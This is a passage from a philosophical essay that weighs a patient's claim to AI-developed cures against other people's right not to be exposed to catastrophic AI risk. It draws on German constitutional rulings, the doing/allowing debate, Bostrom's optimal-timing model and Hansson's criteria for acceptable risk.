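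The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It accepted that officials may license a reactor even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The risk that remains after every necessary precaution is the "residual risk". But it also held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the consequences would be, the lower the probability must be. All branches of the state must try to recognise dangers in time. If new developments cast doubt on parliament's original decision, parliament may have to reconsider it.

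The second ruling is about an experiment at the physics laboratory CERN. In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, asked the Court to make Germany act against CERN's new particle collider. She feared that it would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted the government to use its influence there to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already used.

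The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) refused to take up her complaint, but stated principles that would have helped her if her evidence had been better. A purely theoretical danger can, in exceptional cases, count as an interference with the right to life. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state must act. If a scientific project might lead to an event of "apocalyptic" proportions, scientists must be able to rule it out for practical purposes.

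The judges also distinguished between a state that supervises a dangerous activity and one that takes part in it. If a catastrophe is a scientifically arguable possibility, the state must take suitable precautions against other people's conduct and must not engage in such conduct itself. The right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk divides into positive and negative duties in the same way.

Her complaint failed because she could not offer "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Most physicists thought that any black holes would evaporate at once, and added that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for as long as the Earth had existed. The scientists who disagreed said only that nobody had refuted their models. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a complainant must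 show how a feared disaster might happen, however large it would be. Otherwise, anybody could stop any research project by inventing a dire enough warning.

The Court contrasted her case with its nuclear rulings, in which nobody disputed that radioactivity was deadly and the only question was whether engineers could contain it. Advanced AI falls somewhere between the reactor and the collider. People dispute whether a more capable model could cause a catastrophe, as they did with the collider, but the warnings about AI come from many leading researchers rather than a small minority. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Cosmic rays have produced collisions like the collider's for billions of years, but advanced AI has no comparable natural record to reassure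 people.

A German complainant who feared AI might therefore get past the point where the CERN complaint failed. She would probably still lose, because the Court finds a breach of the duty to protect only if the state has taken no precautions at all or its measures are wholly inadequate, and judges leave disputed scientific assessments to the government. The same deference would help a government that decided to ban a dangerous kind of AI training. The government would have to respect the freedom of research but would not have to prove that the catastrophe was likely.

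### Is the ban enforcement or aid?

Supporters of the ban can now say that the patient has misdescribed what they want from the state.

1. People have a negative right that developers not expose them to catastrophic risk without sufficient justification.
2. Training the banned models would violate that right.
3. The state may stop people from violating negative rights.
4. So the ban enforces a negative right, and nobody should rank it as mere aid.

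The third premise is hard to deny, even for people who want the state to do very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes Nozick's later view that a society should coercively demand only respect for a set of negative rights. If the right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk belongs to that set, a libertarian can support a ban without accepting any duty to help strangers.

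Even if the right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk is a negative right against developers, the state's duty to protect people from that risk is positive, because the state has to act and its resources are limited. This duty is also less strict than the developer's. A police officer who could have prevented a murder and did not bother has done something very wrong, but the murderer has done something worse. Enforcement also does not always take priority over aid. If the police could save either one person from a murderer or two people from drowning, it would be odd to insist that they stop the murderer.

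The argument does show that a developer who would be violating other people's rights has no claim to be left alone. If developers could help the patient only by wronging others, she is like the injured men whose rescuer could reach them only by crushing another man. She then has no negative claim that the right not to be exposed to risk would have to outweigh.

The crucial premise is the second, that the training would be wrongful even if no law forbade it. The state can't establish this by pointing to its own ban. A developer who breaks a ban may well act wrongly, but if that were enough to establish the premise, every prohibition would enforce a right and none would need a justification.

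McCarthy makes the same demand in his account of self-defence. You may use force only to stop an impermissible infringement of somebody's rights, and only in proportion to the danger. Being endangered is not enough, since your neighbour endangers you slightly whenever he lights his gas stove. If a training run's benefits sufficiently outweigh its risk, the run is permissible, and a state that stops it cannot claim to be enforcing anyone's rights.

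The patient's cure is part of that good, so supporters of the ban have to weigh her interests to find out whether the risk was wrongful. They cannot use the enforcement argument to avoid doing so. She is one person among billions, but many other patients are in her position.

McCarthy allows people to impose a risk without asking for consent when asking would be too burdensome, but only if the benefits already justify the risk. A developer therefore could not excuse itself merely by saying that it was impossible to ask eight billion people. Without the condition about benefits, a company's duty to ask for consent would weaken as it endangered more people.

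The argument also depends on judging risks by the evidence, not by their outcome. The state has to decide before training begins, when nobody knows how it will end. If only actual harm could violate rights, a ban on a model that would have been harmless would not have enforced any right, and officials could never know whether they had banned such a model. On an evidence-based view like Oberdiek's, they can know enough to act, provided they have investigated properly.

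Even then, the argument may justify only part of the ban. Suppose one company trains its models with no containment and no tests, while another has spent years making the same kind of training safe. Stopping the first company could enforce people's rights. But if the second has reduced the danger to a level that the training's benefits justify, stopping it enforces nobody's rights. The state might still have a good reason to stop both, perhaps because inspectors cannot tell them apart. On Nozick's principle, it may then owe the careful company compensation for the burden of this precaution. The patient may also have a complaint again, because the state stopped a company that was willing and entitled to help her.

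## How does each reading change the claim's weight against catastrophic risk?

Supporters of the ban have to compare the patient's claim with the claims of the people the training would endanger, even if they present the ban as enforcing other people's rights. Many philosophers think such comparisons depend on the kinds of rights involved as well as on how many people stand to lose. In their view, a negative right normally takes precedence over a positive one, even if more people hold the positive one.

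### Why negative rights might take precedence

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two people who can each save five people through an action that kills one other. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five workmen and towards one. A judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone innocent.

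Foot argues that the driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so two negative duties conflict and he should do as little injury as he can. The judge injures nobody if he does nothing, so he has to weigh a duty not to injure against a duty to bring aid, which is normally weaker. For example, parents have a very strict duty to feed their children, but they may not murder somebody to get the food.

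Another of Foot's cases is closer to AI. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move. Nobody wants him to die, and his death would not help the others. Foot still thinks this is quite different from giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs the whole supply, because making the gas would injure one person to aid others, while giving out the drug only involves choosing whom to aid. A developer who trains a dangerous model in the hope of curing diseases resembles the hospital with the gas, except that the fumes are certain to kill and the model may do no harm.

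These cases show that people treat negative duties as stricter, but not why they should. Quinn (1989) tried to give a reason in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, and Woollard reconstructs his argument in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*.

1. Positive rights cannot take precedence over negative ones. If they did, we should kill two people whenever that would save one. But the two would then be in danger of death, so they would have positive rights to be saved, and these would together outweigh the right of the one.
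2. Positive and negative rights cannot be equally strong either. If they were, other people could destroy your body whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose. You would have no special say over your body, so it would not really be yours.
3. Therefore negative rights take precedence.

The main objection, from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, is that the argument shows at most that some rights must take precedence over others, not that negative rights must. We could instead rank rights concerning the upper half of the body above those concerning the lower half. That would be absurd, but Quinn's argument doesn't explain why it would be worse than his own ranking.

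Woollard (2013) offers her account of ownership in *If This Is My Body* to fill this gap. The ranking is not arbitrary if nothing really belongs to us without a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it. A rule that covered only the upper half of the body would leave the other half unprotected.

This is a good answer to Howard-Snyder, but it helps the case for the ban more than the patient's case against it. An AI catastrophe would destroy people's bodies, which is what Quinn and Woollard want negative rights to prevent. The ban does not damage the patient's body or take anything she owns. So even if it interferes with her, their argument gives little reason to treat that interference as much worse than a failure to help.

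A more general objection is that the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral importance in itself. James Rachels imagined two men who each want to inherit a fortune from a young cousin. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men behave equally badly.

Quinn answers that doing harm is harder to *justify* than allowing it, though it may look no worse when neither is justified. Greed could not justify what either man does. But if Jones could have saved the child only by letting five others drown, he might have been right to let the child die, while it would still have been wrong for him to drown a child to save five. The training ban resembles the case with five others, because both sides have serious reasons.

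Negative rights may still give way when enough is at stake. Foot left this open, saying she was not arguing that it is always wrong to injure one person to aid others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

### Four combinations

The patient's claim is negative or positive, depending on the reading. The people in danger have a negative claim against the developer, who must not endanger them, and a positive claim against the state, which must protect them. The patient's claim can therefore be paired with theirs in four ways.

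| Reading of the patient's claim | Risk right held against the developer | Risk right held against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative against negative: neither has precedence | Negative against positive: precedence favours the patient and the developer |
| Positive | Positive against negative: precedence favours the people in danger | Positive against positive: neither has precedence |

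Suppose the patient's claim is negative and the people in danger also have a negative claim, against the developer. If the state bans the training, it interferes with the patient, and if it does not, the developer interferes with everyone else. This resembles the tram driver's choice, although the state would be responsible for only one of the two interferences. Since both claims are negative, the decision has to depend on how many people are affected and how large the danger is.

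If the patient's claim is positive and the risk right is held against the developer, the developer is like the hospital with the gas, because it would endanger some people to aid others. The risk right therefore normally takes precedence, though the patient could still win if the danger were tiny and the cures were certain.

If the patient's claim is positive and the risk right is held against the state, both sides are asking the state for help. Foot would treat this like the scarce drug, and have the state help the larger number. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a reply to Foot's essay. She thought a doctor who gave the whole dose to the one patient would wrong nobody, because none of the other five could say that the doctor owed it to him. She accepted that their greater number is a good reason to help them. On her view, the state could either protect the public or hasten the cures without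 wronging the side it didn't help.

The remaining combination favours the developer. The patient asks the state not to interfere with her, while the people in danger ask it to stop somebody else. Foot held that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them. In her example, a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one, and you may refuse even though the five will suffer. An opponent of the ban can likewise argue that the state may not interfere with patients to prevent a catastrophe that developers, not the state, would cause.

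The analogy is weaker than it looks, because torturing an innocent person on the tyrant's orders is very different from arresting the tyrant. If the police arrest him, his family may lose their income, but the police need not treat that loss as seriously as if they had robbed the family. If the developers would be wronging the people they endanger, the patient's position is similar to the family's, because she loses something she would have gained from a wrong that the state stopped.

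If the training would wrong nobody, however, the developers are not like the tyrant, and the precedence of negative rights gives the patient a real advantage. This is most likely when the state stops a careful company as a precaution.

### How much must the ban reduce the risk?

Precedence has to have some limit, and a numerical example shows how much depends on where it lies. Let:

- *B* be the number of people who die because the ban delays cures;
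- *N* be the number of people a catastrophe would kill;
- *p* be the amount by which the ban lowers the probability of that catastrophe;
- *w* be the number of failures to help that count as much as one interference.

If both sides' losses have the same weight, the ban is justified when *pN* is greater than *B*, meaning it saves more lives on average than it loses. If only the risk counts as an interference, the ban is justified when *wpN* is greater than *B*. If only the ban counts as one, it is justified when *pN* is greater than *wB*.

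For a very high estimate of *B*, we can use the figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) of 170,000 deaths every day from disease, ageing and other tragedies, or about 62 million a year. For a more modest estimate, suppose that the delay leads to 100,000 deaths, fewer than occur worldwide in a day. Let *N* be 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, and let *w* be 10.

| What counts as an interference | Threshold for *p* if *B* is 62 million | Threshold for *p* if *B* is 100,000 |
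|---|---|---|
| Both the ban and the risk, or neither | 0.78% | 0.00125% |
| Only the risk | 0.078% | 0.000125% |
| Only the ban | 7.8% | 0.0125% |

The higher estimate assumes that the banned models would have prevented every death in the world for a year, including those from car crashes and murders. No model is likely to do that soon. A cure would also not reach everyone as soon as it was discovered.

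The probability *p* is the amount by which a ban reduces the chance of catastrophe, not the chance itself. If training has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe now and would have the same chance after a one-year ban, the ban only postpones the danger and *p* is close to zero. If researchers use the year to bring the chance down to 9%, *p* is one percentage point. If the ban drives the same training to another country, *p* may be zero or even negative.

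Whether the ban is justified can depend on what counts as an interference. Suppose the ban lowers the risk by one percentage point (*p*) and the delay causes 62 million deaths. The ban is justified if both sides' losses count equally, or if only the risk counts as an interference. If only the ban counts as one, it is not justified, because it would have to lower the risk by 7.8 points.

Switching from the positive to the negative reading of the patient's claim raises the threshold tenfold, from 0.078% to 0.78% if the risk right is held against the developer, and from 0.78% to 7.8% if it is held against the state. The reading matters only if *p* falls between the two thresholds. On either reading, someone who thinks the ban lowers the risk by 20 points should support it, and someone who thinks it has no effect should oppose it.

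With the lower estimate, the reading matters much less often. If the delay causes 100,000 deaths, a ban that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point passes easily in all four combinations. Changing the estimate of *B* from 62 million to 100,000 divides the thresholds by 620, while changing the reading multiplies or divides them by only 10. A dispute between people who think the danger is real and people who think the medical benefits are enormous is therefore likely to depend more on the facts than on the reading.

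The example also assumes that every interference has the same weight, which Quinn's argument gives us reason to doubt. If a failure to help has a weight of 1, blocking undiscovered cures a weight of 2, and endangering people a weight of 10, the threshold for the higher estimate is 0.16%. This threshold is closer to the result for the positive reading than to 7.8%, even though the patient has shown that the ban interferes with her.

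### Objections to weighing by numbers

Some philosophers would reject the example whatever numbers we chose. With *w* set at 10, a surgeon could kill one healthy person whose organs would save eleven others, which very few people would permit.

A much larger *w* would rule out the surgeon, but it could also rule out bans that prevent a catastrophe. If *w* were 130 and only the ban counted as an interference, the 62 million deaths from delay would outweigh the deaths of everyone on Earth, so even a ban that was certain to prevent human extinction could not be justified. No single weight seems to work for both the surgeon and the catastrophe. More plausibly, negative rights forbid ordinary trade-offs but can be overridden when very many lives are at stake. On that view, the patient may have a negative right that a large enough risk could override but an ordinary public benefit could not.

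In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) raises another objection to adding up risks. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, so the expected number is 10. Yet a reasonable person might refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to make one man bear so much of the danger. Multiplying expected deaths by a weight does not account for how the danger is shared.

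Hansson also questions the usual reason for relying on expected deaths, which is that good and bad luck even out. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year. A catastrophe that kills everyone happens at most once, so luck can't even out. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk saves 80 million lives on average, but the ban would actually either save billions of people or make no difference to whether people survive a catastrophe.

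This means that a cautious government is not necessarily irrational if it accepts more expected deaths to avoid the worst outcome, though it doesn't prove that expected deaths are irrelevant. A patient can reply that her own death would be just as final for her.

### Bostrom on life expectancy

Bostrom argues that even a large risk may be worth taking. His paper is about superintelligence, not just the next generation of models, and he asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without surgery he will probably die within months. Similarly, nearly everyone alive today will die within several decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

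In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would make life expectancy about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates without and with superintelligence, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life in each case. Launching immediately is then better than never launching if:

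*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The 97% comes mostly from the very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years and did not make life any better, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 67%.

A government could also wait for developers to make superintelligence safer. Suppose the initial risk is *R* and safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

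*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*R*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the formula gives a delay of zero. With an initial risk of 50%, it gives these results.

| Remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. When progress is very slow, people die while waiting for almost no added safety, and when it is very fast, they soon have most of the safety they could get. With an initial risk of 5% and 10% progress a year, the optimal delay under the formula is zero.

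In Bostrom's more realistic versions of the model, caring less about the distant future or being more averse to risk usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a better quality of life afterwards usually shortens it. He also assumes that researchers can make safety progress fastest once the system is finished. In many of his scenarios, they should therefore finish it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

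These results count against a one-year ban that starts too early, when researchers have little to study, but a well-timed one could be better than none. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He also notes that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source would make longer delays reasonable, because fewer people would die while waiting.

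His model overstates the harm of a short delay in one respect. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. In a world of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The real death rate is low now because many people are young, and it will rise as they age.

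### What life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom compares life expectancies without asking whether anyone would violate a right. He counts a death from disease the same as a death that a developer causes, which in effect sets *w* at 1. The hoped-for gain of 1,360 years is so large that a moderate weight cannot cancel it. If we count each year of life that superintelligence destroys as ten years lost to disease, the acceptable risk in his simplest model falls from 97% to 77%. Even a weight of 100 leaves it at 25%.

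A stronger objection is that rights do not work like weights. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of the population that dies. On that interpretation, a policy certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable under his simplest model if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. He does not propose such a policy, and life expectancy alone cannot explain why it would be more objectionable than giving everyone the same small chance of living that long.

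The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on him against his will would wrong him, even if the operation raised his life expectancy. A developer who launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who have refused it.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a complete prohibition, which he thinks is too much, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

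Majority consent would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not fully answer the objection from rights. A majority can accept a risk for itself, but people who vote against it still have a complaint if they had a right not to be exposed. If a majority can override that right, we need to know why a large enough benefit could not override it too.

Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He guesses, without survey data, that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does account for risk aversion. He points out that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and finds that typical levels of risk aversion lengthen the best delay but don't change his overall conclusions. But someone who cares little about living for centuries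 isn't necessarily risk-averse. She disagrees with Bostrom about how much the extra years are worth.

Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers people who care about their relatives and argues that the effects roughly cancel, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, but a year's delay would not.

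Bostrom considers existing people, as his title indicates, and leaves future generations for later work. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has told other critics that he would not endorse this focus all things considered, and that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions.

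The charge is partly unfair, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully accept, and Bostrom openly says what he is leaving out. But the first sentence of his abstract presents the surgery analogy without those limits. Also, the fact that governments neglect future people doesn't show that they should.

Bostrom also finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best delay becomes shorter. This gives the patient a serious moral argument that does not require showing that the ban interferes with her. But this argument is about what the state should prefer, and does not establish that other people must accept the danger for her sake.

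### Benefits as a justification for risk

Hansson, who made mutual advantage a condition of acceptable risk, rejects the idea that one person's benefit can simply outweigh another person's risk. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000) gives the example of a polluting factory whose total benefits to Sweden exceed the total harm to health. The neighbours breathe all the pollution but receive only a small share of the money, so the country's gain is not enough to justify exposing them.

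He therefore starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others. Exceptional cases aside, others may override this right only when doing so is in the exposed person's own interest. In his 2003 version of the criterion, the exposure must be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A system that lets people drive may well meet this condition.

Hansson does not require everyone's actual consent. If he did, anyone could veto another person's driving or coal fire, and nobody could do very much. He also does not think that a right against risk can disappear below some fixed probability. Traditional theories of rights forbid stealing even a penny, so they have no obvious way to decide how small a risk is small enough.

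Hansson's criterion changes how the patient's benefits count. Suppose that training a model adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk of death. One person in 20 has a disease like the patient's, and the model's cures would raise their chances of survival by 20 points. Everyone else gains only a tenth of a point, because most of the cures would not help or reach them. The average gain is about 1.1 points, more than twice the added risk, so training is justified if we simply compare totals. It still fails Hansson's criterion, because 19 people in 20 are worse off and the patient's gain cannot justify exposing them to the added risk.

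Now suppose governments and developers share the benefits more widely, so that the others gain one point each. Everyone is then better off with the training than without it, and the exposure may be acceptable. The benefits help justify the risk because the people who bear it receive them. The patient is no longer asserting a right to those benefits against everyone else.

This makes the villager's right to benefit from science a condition of taking the risk, because a developer who wants to expose him to danger has to show that he will share in the results. The patient therefore has a reason to support wide access to AI medicine even if she only wants her own cure. Without wide access, she may have no good answer if the villager asks why he should be in danger for her.

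Bostrom's argument partly meets this criterion. He asks whether superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today, which appeals to the interests of those who would bear the risk. But he mostly compares averages, and he admits that the best timing differs from person to person. To meet the criterion fully, he would have to show that a healthy young person without access to good medicine would also gain, and that the system was fair to her.

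Hansson's general criterion does not specify exactly where to draw the boundary of the "system". If the system covers only a single training run, at least one of eight billion people will almost certainly lose, and that person would in effect have a veto. A system that covers every risk and benefit in modern life may be so broad that almost any dangerous project passes. Something in between seems right, such as a set of rules for all advanced AI that includes safety standards and ways of sharing the gains.

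The patient can also try to use the criterion against the state by arguing that the ban exposes her to a greater risk of dying from her disease, and that the state must show her how this works to her advantage. The state may be unable to do so if she will die before the delayed cures arrive. It will reply that Hansson's right protects her from risks that other people impose, whereas her danger comes from the disease. Who is right again depends on whether blocking help counts as interfering with the person who needs it.
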